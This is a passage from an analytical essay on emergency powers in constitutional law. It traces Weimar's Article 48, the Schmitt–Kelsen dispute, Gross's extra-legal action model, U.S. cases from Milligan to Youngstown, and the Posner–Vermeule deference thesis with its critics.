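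German jurists disagreed about how far the power went. Most held that the president could suspend only the seven listed rights. Schmitt argued that the president could temporarily override almost any article if necessary, but could not permanently change the constitution or alter the positions of the president, the cabinet and the Reichstag. Practice was closer to Schmitt's view. Governments set up special courts, for instance, despite a constitutional ban on exceptional courts, and the ordinary judges allowed it. Judges also let the president and the Reichstag decide whether an emergency existed.

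During the great inflation of 1923, the Reichstag took a more careful approach, passing enabling acts that let the cabinet make laws for a limited period. These acts required the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. The October act would lapse if any party left or joined the cabinet, and the Reichstag could revoke any decree made under it. The act lasted three weeks, during which the cabinet issued 36 decrees and created a new currency. A second act followed in December and expired in February 1924. According to the historian Stibbe, the centrist parties behind these acts saw them as temporary dictatorship on terms that parliament responsibly set.

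This is good evidence that law can control emergency government even in a severe crisis. But the episode was also a warning, because when the Reichstag returned in 1924 and began to criticise individual decrees, the government insisted that it accept or reject them all together. After several weeks Ebert dissolved the Reichstag, and the next one left the programme alone.

From January 1925 to July 1930, governments used Article 48 only to revoke earlier decrees. The emergency power was almost dormant again, though the article's text had not changed.

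### Government by decree

The Great Depression ended that period. On 16 July 1930, the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's tax and budget plans by 256 votes to 193, and President Paul von Hindenburg enacted them under Article 48. Two days later, according to Weimarer Republik's *July 1930*, the Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to annul the decree. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, and the government reissued the decree in modified form.

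The September election raised the Nazis from 12 seats to 107 and the Communists from 54 to 77. The Social Democrats had moved the July annulment, and together with the Nazis and Communists they had enough seats to revoke any decree. But revocation could lead to another dissolution and election, and on 6 December 1930 they voted against repealing Brüning's latest decrees, as Weimarer Republik's *December 1930* records.

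The normal process of legislation then almost disappeared. Johnson (2020), in *Executives in Crisis*, quotes these annual counts from the historian Eberhard Kolb:

| Year | Emergency decrees | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Days the Reichstag sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 5 | 98 | 94 |
| 1931 | 44 | 34 | 42 |
| 1932 | 66 | 5 | 13 |

A decree could cover a great deal. One issued in December 1931 cut wages, rents, interest rates and prices together.

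### Who should guard the constitution?

While Brüning was governing by decree, Schmitt and Kelsen argued about who should protect the constitution. In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931), Schmitt chose the president over a constitutional court. He argued that because the whole people elected the president, the president stood above the parties as a neutral power who could mediate between them and, if parliament broke down, preserve the state. Schmitt considered the president's powers under Article 48 indispensable to this role.

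Kelsen, who had helped draft Austria's constitution and had served on its constitutional court, replied the same year in *Who Should Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* He argued that guarding a constitution means checking the officials who could break it. In Germany these included the president and his ministers, above all when they used Article 48. Kelsen held that nobody should judge his own case. The idea of a neutral head of state came from nineteenth-century defences of monarchy, and he did not think it suited a president elected in a contest between parties.

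Schmitt had also objected that a court deciding constitutional disputes would be making political decisions. Kelsen accepted that it would, to some extent, because he thought every judge has some discretion where the law is open and a legislator just has more. He did not think this was a reason to prefer a president, who had even more discretion than a court and was himself a party to the dispute.

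Events the next year confirmed Kelsen's doubts about the president. In May 1932, Brüning still had a majority in the Reichstag, but Hindenburg, who came from the landowning class of eastern Germany, refused to sign a decree dividing bankrupt estates there to help the unemployed. Brüning resigned because he couldn't govern without Article 48. Hindenburg replaced him with Franz von Papen, whose cabinet depended on the president rather than on parliament.

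On 20 July 1932, Papen used Article 48 to remove the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state, and put himself in charge. That government, led by the Social Democrats, was one of the Republic's last strong defenders. Papen claimed that Prussia had failed to control street violence, though he had contributed to it by lifting Brüning's ban on the Nazi storm troops. The ousted ministers sued, and Schmitt represented the national government.

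In October the constitutional tribunal, the Staatsgerichtshof, upheld the takeover, except that it barred Papen from replacing Prussia's representatives in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states. Rossiter thought the judges might have done better with more courage, though they lacked the United States Supreme Court's established power of review. Kelsen had a sound reason to distrust the president, but this court gave the constitution little protection. A guardian of the constitution must be independent of the executive and willing to question the executive's account of the facts.

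The Reichstag tried once more on 12 September 1932, voting overwhelmingly against Papen, but he had already produced a dissolution order that Hindenburg had signed in advance. The stated reason for the dissolution was that the Reichstag was expected to demand the revocation of a decree.

Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933 and then dissolved the Reichstag again. After a fire gutted the Reichstag building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which suspended the seven rights until further notice. The Reichstag was not sitting, so it could not revoke the decree. In March, after new elections, the Enabling Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws for four years, including ones that departed from the constitution. The police had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and only the Social Democrats voted against the act. In form the act was a delegation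 like those of 1923, but it gave the Reichstag no right to revoke anything the cabinet did.

### Did Weimar prove Schmitt right?

Some of the record supports Schmitt. The drafters didn't foresee that presidents would use Article 48 to set taxes and wages. When the Reichstag could not agree on a programme, someone had to act, and the president did. Judges would not rule on whether the emergency was real.

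But the president made these decisions within the law. Article 48 gave him the decree power, and other articles let him dissolve the Reichstag and choose the chancellor. In July 1930, the Reichstag had the information, the legal power and the will to stop him, but it lost because he could dissolve it. That was a fault in the rules, and other drafters have avoided it. France's 1958 constitution bars the president from dissolving the National Assembly while he uses his emergency powers. After the Second World War, Bavaria, Hesse and Württemberg-Baden adopted clauses similar to Article 48 but strengthened the legislature's control.

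The Reichstag's later failure to check the decrees is harder to blame on the drafting. Rossiter counts only two formal demands for revocation in thirteen years, one in December 1921, when Ebert complied, and one in July 1930. Johnson argues that Article 48 let deputies avoid difficult decisions, because decrees stood unless the Reichstag objected. This is the temptation Bracher described, and it explains part of their conduct. The Social Democrats also had a more respectable reason for tolerating Brüning, which was their fear that an election would help the Nazis.

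Rossiter suggested that requiring the Reichstag to approve decrees might have strengthened the Republic. The rule would probably have helped most in 1930, when the parties loyal to the constitution could still have formed a majority and would have had to bargain over the budget. By July 1932, the Nazis and Communists, both enemies of the Republic, held 319 of the 608 seats and could have used the rule to block every decree without agreeing on any measures of their own. Rossiter thought that Germany's troubles went far deeper than one article of the constitution.

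The Weimar case is evidence of a fault in the constitution's design and of a legislature that stopped resisting, first out of calculation and then because its majority no longer wanted the Republic. It supports Schmitt's observation that when a constitution deadlocks, someone ends up making the decision. It doesn't support his stronger claim that law could not have limited that person, since Germany had limited the person who held that power in 1923.

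### Schmitt and the Nazis

Schmitt joined the Nazi party in May 1933 and became president of its association of jurists that November. He defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. He lost his power in 1936, after rivals attacked him as a late and opportunistic convert, but remained a party member and a Berlin professor until 1945. The Allies detained him but never charged him. He did not repent, and he never held a university post again.

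Some scholars think Schmitt's Weimar work can be separated from his support for the Nazi regime. George Schwab, who translated Schmitt into English, sees him as a defender of the Republic until 1933. In 1932 Schmitt argued that parties hostile to the constitution should not have an equal chance to win power, and wanted Hindenburg to use his full powers against them. On this reading, he went over to Hitler out of ambition. Others, including David Dyzenhaus and William Scheuerman, argue that his hostility to liberalism and his antisemitism had already disposed him to support the regime.

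The 1932 argument supports Schwab's reading, but in the same year Schmitt helped Papen defend the removal of Prussia's elected government. Schmitt's theory can be only partly separated from his politics. Anyone can accept that law presupposes some order and that nobody can foresee every crisis, and the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule drew on Schmitt when they argued for deference to the executive. His preference for a decider whom no law binds is much harder to separate, because someone who shares it can dislike what Hitler decided in 1933 but has no legal ground for objecting to it.

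### Agamben's permanent exception

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben turned Schmitt's idea into a criticism of modern states. In *State of Exception* (2003), he argued that the exception was becoming the normal way of governing. He traced the practice from the French Charter of 1814 through Lincoln, the First World War and Britain's Emergency Powers Act of 1920 to the French Fifth Republic. He noted that the Nazis never repealed the Reichstag Fire Decree, so in legal terms the whole Third Reich was a twelve-year state of exception.

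In Johnson's summary, the law professor Kim Lane Scheppele makes the more limited claim that the United States has lived under one emergency or another almost continuously since the First World War, and that the powers it uses for each "small emergency" become part of ordinary government.

A serious objection to Agamben is that he puts very different things into one category. Under the British act of 1920, emergency regulations lapsed after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approved them. The Reichstag Fire Decree was nearly the opposite, and Schmitt, who reserved the word "exception" for the suspension of the entire order, would not have used it for both. If they are stages of one development, it is hard to explain why Britain kept its parliament and Germany lost its own. Weimar also does not fit a steady slide into permanent emergency, since Article 48 was almost unused for more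 than five years.

Agamben's defenders can answer that the emergency power survived those years and was still available to Brüning, and that the economic decrees of 1922 and 1923 gave him a model for using it. This is a fair reply, and it makes their claim one about precedent, that each use of an emergency power makes a later and worse use easier. Evidence can settle how often that happens. Researchers have since used data from the Covid-19 pandemic to challenge the broader Schmittian view that checks give way in a crisis.

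## Two ways to leave the law unchanged in a crisis

Some lawyers fear emergency precedents so much that, unlike Rossiter and Ackerman, they would write no special rules for a crisis. They expect such rules to outlast the danger or spread to unrelated cases. They disagree about what officials should do when the ordinary law seems to stand in the way of saving the country. Some think officials must obey it anyway, while others think officials may break it as long as they admit it and accept the judgment that follows.

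In *Chaos and Rules*, the law professor Oren Gross (2003) called the demand that officials obey ordinary law even in a crisis the "business as usual" model. For extreme cases he preferred extra-legal action, in which officials openly break the law. Both positions reject what he called accommodation, in which judges stretch old rules, or legislators write new ones, to fit the crisis. Accommodation assumes that people can keep an emergency separate from normal life, and Gross thought history contradicted this. Judges reuse rulings from terrorism cases in ordinary criminal ones, legislatures copy emergency provisions into permanent statutes with little debate, and new agencies stay open after the danger has passed.

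### The same law in war and peace

The classic American statement of business as usual is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex Parte Milligan* (1866). Lambdin Milligan, a civilian, had lived in Indiana for twenty years. Soldiers arrested him at home in October 1864, and a military commission sentenced him to death for disloyal activities, although Indiana had stayed in the Union and its courts were open. President Andrew Johnson commuted the sentence to life imprisonment. In April 1866 all nine justices agreed that the commission had no authority to try him.

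The justices in *Ex parte Milligan* disagreed about why the military trial was unlawful. Justice David Davis, writing for five of them, called the Constitution "a law for rulers and people, equally in war and in peace". He allowed for the suspension of habeas corpus but otherwise held that the government already had every power it needed to preserve itself. He concluded that not even Congress could have authorised a military trial for a civilian where the courts were open. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, writing for the other four, thought that Congress could have authorised such trials in a place of great and imminent public danger, but had not done so.

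Davis's rule is easier to defend than his rhetoric. He accepted martial law in places where actual war had closed the courts, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the Constitution protects everyone "under all circumstances". But the rule only requires judges to determine whether the courts are open, which they know better than anyone and can decide without the executive's secret intelligence.

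A more damaging criticism is that the Court ruled a year after the war had ended. In 1863 it had refused to hear a similar challenge from Clement Vallandigham, an Ohio politician whom a military commission had convicted over an antiwar speech. Hyman's *Milligan, Ex Parte 4 Wallace 2 (1866)* describes the justices as avoiding confrontations that year. Davis wrote the opinion with future wars in mind. In a private letter of 1867 he said it would have been worth nothing in future if the Court had "cowardly toadied" to the prevailing mood.

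In the First World War, the Court's majority moved away from Davis's view and towards Chase's. In 1942, as Teaching American History's *Ex parte Milligan* notes, the Court allowed a military trial and death sentence for an American captured as a Nazi spy. But lawyers and judges were still citing Davis in the terrorism cases that followed September 2001. An introduction in the *Journal of Supreme Court History* (2003) calls the Court's wartime record mixed, which is a fair description.

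### Justice Jackson and the loaded weapon

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had stayed in a part of California after the army ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, though he thought it "dangerous idealism" to expect every military order in a war zone to meet the usual constitutional tests, and he accepted that an army must care more about success than legality. He argued that courts should not approve such orders, because an order usually ends with the emergency, while a ruling that it is constitutional creates a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

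Gross reads Jackson's dissent as support for extra-legal action, because Jackson expected the army to go beyond the law and thought the main restraint on it was the judgment of its contemporaries and of history. The other part of the dissent supports business as usual, since Jackson wanted judges to apply the ordinary Constitution when a case reached them. Neither part would have helped the people in the camps much, because Jackson would have refused to convict Korematsu but did not want courts to interfere with the army as it carried out the removal.

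There is little evidence for his particular fear. No later court used *Korematsu* to approve another mass removal, and in 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that it had been wrong on the day the Court decided it. But he wrote this in an opinion that upheld a president's national-security restrictions on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, which shows that judges can reject a precedent and still defer to the president in much the same way.

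Jackson returned to the subject in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled against him by 6 to 3. In a concurring opinion that judges have relied on ever since, Jackson sorted presidential power into three categories:

1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation, and his power is at its greatest.
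2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. In this "zone of twilight", the answer is likely to depend on events.
3. The president acts against Congress's will, and his power is at its lowest. He can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress has over the matter.

Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it, so Jackson put Truman in the third category.

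The government also claimed that presidents have an inherent power to handle emergencies. Jackson answered that the Constitution's framers knew how easily a crisis becomes a pretext, and probably suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". Officials who gain authority by declaring a crisis have an incentive to declare one. Jackson looked at Germany, France and Britain and concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them, which is the point of Rossiter's second and ninth criteria.

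Jackson's position is less absolute than Davis's, because he let Congress grant emergency powers by statute. It also makes the restraint depend on Congress, and he warned that only Congress could keep its power "from slipping through its fingers". Still, Truman gave the mills back at once. The case is the best evidence that a president will obey a ruling against him in wartime, although Korea was a limited war and the seizure lacked solid public support.

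### Holes in the law

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, one of Schmitt's critics, defended legality more fully in *The Constitution of Law* (2006). He argued that law includes principles, such as fairness and the duty to give reasons, that bind officials even under a sweeping emergency statute, and that judges should read the statute in light of them. He warned against legal "black holes", where officials act without any legal control, and "grey holes", where some procedures exist but are too weak to constrain anyone. He thought grey holes were worse because they let a government claim to be acting lawfully.

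Dyzenhaus did not expect judges to manage alone. He wanted legislatures and governments to devise controls that could work in an emergency, and took an interest in Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, where security-cleared lawyers can challenge secret evidence on behalf of a suspect who may not see it. Such bodies help a rival institution that lacks information, but they do much less when that institution has the information and would rather not use it.

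### Breaking the law openly

The idea that rulers may sometimes break the law for the public's sake is much older than Gross. In chapter 14 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke called this power prerogative, "the Power of doing publick good without a Rule". Legislators can't foresee everything and may act too slowly, so Locke thought the executive must be able to act without the law and sometimes against it. In his view, the people silently consent to this as long as the ruler uses the power for their good. If he doesn't, no judge on earth can decide between him and the people, and they can only rebel. Locke also wrote that the reigns of good princes had been the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors claimed the same powers.

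Thomas Jefferson required something closer to a trial for officials who break the law in a crisis. His 1810 letter to John B. Colvin, written after he left the presidency, puts saving the country above obeying the written law, since losing the country would mean losing the law as well. His examples include George Washington, who turned his cannon on a private house during the battle of Germantown. But officials who break the law must "risk themselves on great occasions" and trust their country to judge them justly on the information they had at the time. Jefferson did not extend this reasoning to minor officials or to cases where there was time to act lawfully.

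Jefferson's limits on breaking the law were looser than they sound. He imagined a president who had a chance to buy the Floridas for a good price a few weeks before Congress met. Normally the president should wait, he thought, but if an opponent was likely to delay the vote until the seller changed his mind, the president should buy first and ask Congress for approval afterwards. Buying land at a good price is hardly a matter of survival, and an opponent's power to delay is one of the checks that Madison wanted.

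Gross built a fuller theory on Jefferson's. Suppose the police hold someone who has certainly planted a bomb and are sure that only torture will make her reveal where it is. Gross would keep the ban on torture absolute. He expects the police to torture her anyway, and asks them to say openly what they did and that it was illegal. The public then decides whether to demand resignations, lawsuits or prosecutions, or to forgive them through an indemnity law, a pardon or re-election. An act can be necessary and still be wrong, and the official responsible may have to answer for it.

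Gross expected two benefits from this. Officials who can't be sure of forgiveness will hesitate before breaking the law. And judges can interpret rights generously, because they know officials can still break the law in a catastrophe and seek forgiveness afterwards.

His favourite precedent is Captain George Little of the US Navy. During hostilities with France, Congress authorised the seizure of ships sailing *to* French ports, but President Adams's order also covered ships sailing *from* them. Little seized one of these. In 1804 the Supreme Court made him pay damages, and Congress later reimbursed him. The legal and political verdicts were separate in this case, but Little was following orders and had not chosen to break the law. General Andrew Jackson is a better example. At New Orleans in 1815, he ignored a judge's writ of habeas corpus and jailed the judge. He paid a $1,000 fine himself,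 and Congress refunded it 29 years later.

### Lincoln in 1861

On 27 April 1861, after mobs in Baltimore had interfered with troop trains bound for Washington, Lincoln authorised the army's commanding general to suspend habeas corpus in Maryland and nearby areas. The Constitution allows suspension when rebellion or invasion makes it necessary for public safety. It does not specify who may order a suspension, though the clause is in the article about Congress.

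In May, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Marylander whom they accused of helping to destroy railway bridges. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the army to bring him to court, and the general in charge refused. In *Ex parte Merryman*, Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, and he had the opinion sent to Lincoln. Quirk's introduction to Rossiter says that "Lincoln disregarded the decision." According to Gross, no other judge tried to restrain the executive in this way during the war.

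Lincoln's message to Congress on 4 July 1861 contained two defences. He relied on Congress to ratify his enlargement of the army and navy, much as Jefferson would have wanted. He defended suspending habeas corpus by asking whether he should let every other law go unexecuted to avoid violating that one. But he then denied having violated it, arguing that the Constitution did not name Congress as the only body that could suspend the writ and that the danger could not wait for Congress to meet. By 1864 he had gone further than Jefferson ever did, claiming that measures "otherwise unconstitutional, might become lawful" if they were indispensable to preserving the nation.

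When Congress ratified the military measures in August 1861, it left the dispute over habeas corpus unsettled. On 3 March 1863 it passed an act that authorised the president to suspend the writ whenever he judged it necessary and protected officials from lawsuits over earlier arrests. By then the government had been holding people without trial for nearly two years.

The act was more than a pardon, however, because Congress also set conditions when it ratified the suspension. Officials had to give federal judges lists of their prisoners, and a prisoner whom a grand jury did not indict could ask for release. Milligan, whom the army had meant to hang, used this procedure through his lawyer in 1865. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government could not defeat it by leaving him off the list, and he was freed.

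Rossiter excused Lincoln, but neither theory in its pure form fits what Lincoln did. Taney stated what the ordinary law required but could not make anyone follow it. Lincoln acted openly, but on the most serious point he denied that he had broken the law, so Congress never had an admitted violation to judge.

### When officials ignore the law

The main objection to business as usual is that officials who believe the country is in danger will do what they think necessary whatever the law says, as *Merryman* illustrates. Francis Biddle, Roosevelt's attorney general, remarked that the Constitution "has not greatly bothered any wartime President". Pretending that officials will obey the law may also damage it. Israeli law limited how the security service could question suspects, but interrogators used force anyway, and in 1987 the Landau Commission, an official inquiry, condemned the hypocrisy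 of a legal system that ignores such conduct.

Gross presents the defenders' replies fairly. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued for saying no "even to the inevitable". Judges may give in under enough pressure, but if the law permits this in advance, they will give in under less. A flat rule can be worth keeping even if governments break it in the worst cases, because it still discourages them from breaking it in others. Officials who know they are breaking the law also have to worry about exposure.

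Davis's supporters can add that a late judgment still has value. When Chief Justice William Rehnquist considered the suggestion that courts should avoid such cases until a war is over, he pointed out that Milligan would have objected to the delay, and that a ruling for liberty sets a precedent for future wars. This reply is weaker than Schauer's, since *Milligan* did not stop the Court from upholding Korematsu's conviction in 1944.

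### When the public approves or never finds out

Judgment afterwards restrains officials only if the people judging are willing to condemn them. Gross cites the law professor Henry Monaghan's warning that the political process will almost always support a popular president who sacrifices the interests of a small, isolated group. Roosevelt won re-election in November 1944, while the government was still holding tens of thousands of Japanese Americans in camps. He had never admitted to breaking the law, so his victory would not count as ratification on Gross's terms, but it suggests how voters would have judged him if he had.

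Gross's account of public fear makes this worse. He argues that frightened people fixate on the worst possible outcome, ignore how unlikely it is and undervalue the long-term cost to their liberties. Yet his model relies on the same people to judge what officials did. He answers that they decide later, after the pressure has lifted, and that the prospect of defending a crime in public makes officials careful. That is plausible for a short crisis, but in an open-ended one, such as the war on terrorism that Quirk described, the pressure may not lift.

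Secrecy is a harder problem, because the public can't judge what it never hears about. Gross notes that even Jefferson, who believed the Constitution gave him no power to make the Louisiana Purchase, acknowledged this in a private letter and not to the public. Gross's model depends on officials confessing, and critics object that someone willing to break other laws in a crisis can break the duty to confess as well. Officials also face less personal risk than in Captain Little's day. Gross concedes that suits against federal officials for violating constitutional rights rarely succeed, and that the government almost always pays when they do.

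His final defence is that no constitution can save a people who no longer care about liberty. That is true, but it applies equally to every other theory of emergency power, so it is no reason to prefer his. Dyzenhaus thought that extra-legal action concedes too much to Schmitt, because it takes officials outside the law when people most need its protection.

### What rivals should do, if each side is right

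Davis's position requires judges to rule against the executive during the crisis and the executive to obey. Lincoln did not obey Taney's ruling, but in 1952 the Court ruled against Truman and he complied. Schauer's version makes a weaker prediction, that judges will often give way, but less and later than they would if the law permitted it. This is hard to test because nobody can observe how a government would have behaved under a softer rule. Both versions predict that courts will reassert the ordinary law after the crisis, as they did in 1866, and that their ruling will restrain the next wartime government, which the 1866 ruling largely failed to do in the 1940s.

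Gross expects legislatures and courts to do little to stop the executive during a crisis and to judge its actions once they are calmer. If he is right, we should see officials admit after a crisis that they broke the law, and legislatures, juries or voters sometimes refuse to forgive them. But by his own account, presidents since Lincoln have invariably claimed that their emergency actions were legal, and Congress has delegated so much power to them that they rarely need to claim otherwise. A legislature that wants to hold them to account must therefore first prove that they broke the law.

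## The case for deferring to the executive

Davis, Jackson and Gross all wanted someone outside the executive to judge its emergency actions, during the crisis or after it. Posner and Vermeule, the law professors who drew on Schmitt, think that in a national security emergency the outsiders should mostly defer to the executive. Their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007) is the best-known defence of the deference thesis. The book's view of what executives do well goes back to Hamilton.

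### Hamilton's single executive

In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Hamilton defended the proposal for a single president. A few of his opponents preferred two or more equal executives, and many more wanted a council whose consent the president would need. Hamilton answered that one man acts with far more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than any group. He thought disagreement inside the executive could frustrate the most important measures in the most critical emergencies and brought no benefit.

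In Federalist No. 70, Alexander Hamilton wanted a fast executive alongside a slow legislature, and he did not conclude that the legislature should give way. In a legislature, he wrote, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because quarrels between parties promote deliberation and check the majority's excesses.

Hamilton also argued that one person is easier to watch than a council, whose members can blame one another until the public gives up trying to find out who was responsible. His case for a single executive therefore rested partly on visibility, which is hard to combine with the secrecy he also praised, and the deference thesis has the same difficulty.

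### From what rivals do to what they should do

Posner and Vermeule's *Terror in the Balance* opens by observing that in national emergencies "the executive acts, Congress acquiesces, and courts defer". Even a critic of the book, the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher, accepted this description as largely right in *Presumptive Validity of Executive Emergency Action?*. Posner and Vermeule also think this tradition has served the United States well, and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, in a review that shares the book's title, quotes their conclusion that "there is no reason to change it".

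The fact that judges defer to the executive in emergencies does not show that they should. They may defer because they correctly recognise that the government knows more than they do, or because they fear the consequences of ruling against it. Only the first reason suggests that they are right to defer.

The recommendation to defer also has strong and weak forms. Posner complains in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11* that people on both sides often blurred the two. He writes that few people believe courts should restrict the executive exactly as much in an emergency as in normal times, and nobody believes the executive should be completely unconstrained.

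A weak form of deference gives the government the benefit of the doubt but leaves the judgment with the court. In *Holmes on Emergencies*, Vermeule finds a version of it in the opinions of Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who sat on the Supreme Court in the early twentieth century. On this view, judges treat an official's claim that an emergency exists as important information but decide for themselves whether it does and whether it has ended.

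*Terror in the Balance* goes much further. Posner and Vermeule say that judges should defer whenever the government's position has any rational basis, "which in effect means that the judges should almost always defer" (quoted in Gary Lawson, *Ordinary Powers in Extraordinary Times*, 2007). To pass this test, a government needs a plausible reason for its measure but does not have to show that the measure works.

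### The argument

Posner and Vermeule start from the claim that security and liberty are both valuable and that nobody can sensibly maximise one without regard to the other. They doubt that American government has many ways left to gain security without giving up some liberty. When a threat grows, security becomes more valuable, so a sensible government gives up some liberty to get more of it. They argue that the executive is better placed than judges or legislators to decide how much liberty to give up.

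The executive commands people trained to counter security threats, can keep secrets, and can act quickly because it is a hierarchy. Congress and the courts work in the open by nature and tradition, and would lose some of their value if they worked in secret. Judges are also generalists, and the independence that protects them from politics deprives them of information about new threats, for which precedents are least helpful.

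A judge who wrongly blocks the government also does more harm in an emergency. Lawson compares a judge who mistakenly insists on a warrant before a drug raid with one who does so before agents break up a plot to destroy major buildings in New York. Posner and Vermeule accept that judges sometimes assess a threat better than the government does, but they call this "wholly fortuitous". They see no reason to expect that overruling the government will improve policy on average, since judges may stop good measures as well as bad ones.

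They think critics exaggerate the danger of abuse because presidents answer to voters. As Posner puts it, a president can hide the inputs of counterterrorism policy but not its output, which is whether terrorists kill civilians. This is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because attacks are rare and voters can learn little from a year without one about whether any particular measure helped. They also can't learn from the absence of attacks whether the government has wrongly detained people.

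Lawson found the main reasoning nearly unanswerable. He also argued that it fits the Constitution's original meaning, a claim Posner and Vermeule did not make. The Fourth Amendment bans "unreasonable" searches, and what is reasonable depends on circumstances. Breaking into a farmhouse without a warrant would normally be unreasonable, but perhaps not in wartime if suspected enemy agents had been going in and out for four hours. The example supports the weak form better than the strong one, since a judge still has to decide whether the search was reasonable.

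### Why a judge would stand aside

The argument is that courts and Congress should defer because they lack information and time. Posner writes that courts can demand secret material but that the government will not hand it over because it fears leaks. If Congress tries to act during an emergency, it may vote on a bill it has not written, debated or even read, as Posner says it did in the 2008 bank rescue.

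Judges also have a less respectable reason to defer, which is that they are blamed more for blocking a measure that was needed than for upholding one that was not. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge doubts whether a security measure is needed. If she blocks it, she sees a 2 percent chance that an attack will follow and bring her 100 units of blame. If she upholds it, she sees a 50 percent chance that it will prove needless and bring her 1 unit of blame. Her expected blame is 0.02 × 100 = 2 for blocking the measure and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for upholding it, so she defers. She would block it only if she put the chance of an attack below 0.5 percent.

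Changing one number at a time shows what would alter her decision.

| Illustrative case | Expected blame for blocking | Expected blame for upholding | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.5 | Defers |
| She becomes certain that the measure is needless | 2 | 1 | Defers |
| The chance of an attack falls to 0.4 percent | 0.4 | 0.5 | Blocks it |
| A scandal raises the blame for upholding a needless measure to 10 | 2 | 5 | Blocks it |

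In the second case, the judge knows that the measure does nothing but still upholds it, because the public may blame her if she strikes it down and an attack follows. Better access to secret files would not change her mind, but a scandal or a fading threat would. This fits the book's remark that judges become bolder as emergencies recede.

A president faces the same incentives. If he skips a measure and an attack follows, he takes most of the blame, while a needless measure does him little harm. He therefore has a reason to adopt measures that do more harm than good, and a judge with similar incentives won't correct him. Posner and Vermeule could reply that the blame is lopsided because the harms are, since a massacre is far worse than an unnecessary search. This is fair when blame roughly tracks harm, but not when the harm falls on people whose complaints officials can ignore without consequence.

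Courts may also avoid a confrontation for fear that the executive will ignore them. In 1942, while the Supreme Court was considering the case of German saboteurs captured in the United States, President Roosevelt told his attorney general that he would have them executed whatever the Court decided. According to the account Posner cites, the justices understood this and ruled for the government. A court that defers for this reason is protecting its own authority, so its ruling is weak evidence of whether the measure was wise.

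### The charge of panic

Many civil libertarians share Gross's view that frightened people judge danger badly. Alarmed people also copy one another, keep their doubts to themselves, and then demand harsh measures, particularly against foreigners and other outsiders. Officials either share the panic or give voters what they want. If this is right, normal constitutional limits are most useful in the situations where Posner and Vermeule would relax them.

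The book gives four answers, which Lawson quotes:

1. Fear is not simply a distortion. It can sharpen thinking and motivate people to act.
2. It is doubtful that fear affects policy much in emergencies, or more than it does in normal times.
3. Even if it does, judges probably could not correct the effect at an acceptable cost to security.
4. Fear does not always favour security. People can also panic about threats to liberty, as Vermeule had already suggested in *Libertarian Panics* (2005).

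Lawson found the fourth answer the most challenging and illustrated it with a law firm whose rate of court sanctions rises by a quarter in a year. The rise does not prove that the firm is out of control, because it may previously have been too timid for its clients' good. Similarly, a government that restricts liberty after an attack has overreacted only if the earlier balance between liberty and security was right and still is. The attack may have revealed that it was wrong.

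This is a good reply to anyone who treats every new restriction as evidence of panic, but it doesn't show that panics in the two directions are equally likely. After an attack, people have a vivid reason to fear terrorists, while most have no personal reason to fear detention. The lopsided blame also pushes officials towards security even if they stay calm.

Ní Aoláin objects that the book draws its lessons from six American emergencies and handles comparisons with other countries badly. A sample that includes only countries whose constitutions survived their emergencies, and so leaves out Weimar Germany, is a poor guide to how often fear does lasting damage.

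### The charge of harm to minorities

In 1938 a footnote in the Supreme Court's *Carolene Products* decision suggested that judges should look harder at laws aimed at minorities, because the political process may fail to protect them. Critics of emergency measures say that such failures are especially likely in a crisis. Posner and Vermeule's article *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* (2006) argues that these failures are no more likely than in normal times, and that courts are less able to correct them in a crisis.

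They add in the book that a majority may also allow too much liberty. If terrorists mostly attack large cities, voters elsewhere bear little of the risk and may refuse restrictions that would protect city-dwellers. According to *Democratic Failure and Emergencies*, a student note in the *Virginia Law Review*, they concede that minorities may lose out during emergencies but say that the same happens in normal times.

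Even if Posner and Vermeule are right about how often minorities lose, the harm from losing may be much greater in an emergency, because emergency measures are harsher than ordinary ones. Japanese Americans on the Pacific coast had suffered discrimination for years, but the government did not put them in camps until 1942. Posner and Vermeule decline to judge, even in hindsight, whether the camps were justified, because they lack the expertise. Fisher points out that they nevertheless call the Supreme Court's decision "notorious".

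The argument that voters restrain presidents is weakest when the people harmed cannot vote. Stephen Holmes, a law professor at New York University, writes in *In Case of Emergency* (2009) that talk of trading "liberty" for "security" hides whose liberty and whose security are at stake. After September 2001, he argues, most Americans gave up little, while foreign captives, who could not vote, lost a great deal.

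### Holmes and the nurses

Holmes's main argument challenges the assumption that constraint makes emergency action less effective. While his daughter lay in a coma after a fall, two nurses rushed in to give her a transfusion. One read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from her chart, then they swapped and did it again. They knew that every second mattered, but they took the time to follow this script because it can prevent fatal mistakes that people make under pressure. Holmes also cites a study of intensive care units in Michigan, where bloodstream infections fell by two thirds within three months after the units introduced a five-step checklist.

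He concludes that urgency is a reason to follow rules, since there is no time to think. Defenders of executive discretion, he argues, confuse urgency with novelty. A trauma case is urgent but familiar. The threat of nuclear terrorism was new after 2001, but it would last for decades, so the government had time to consult and revise its plans.

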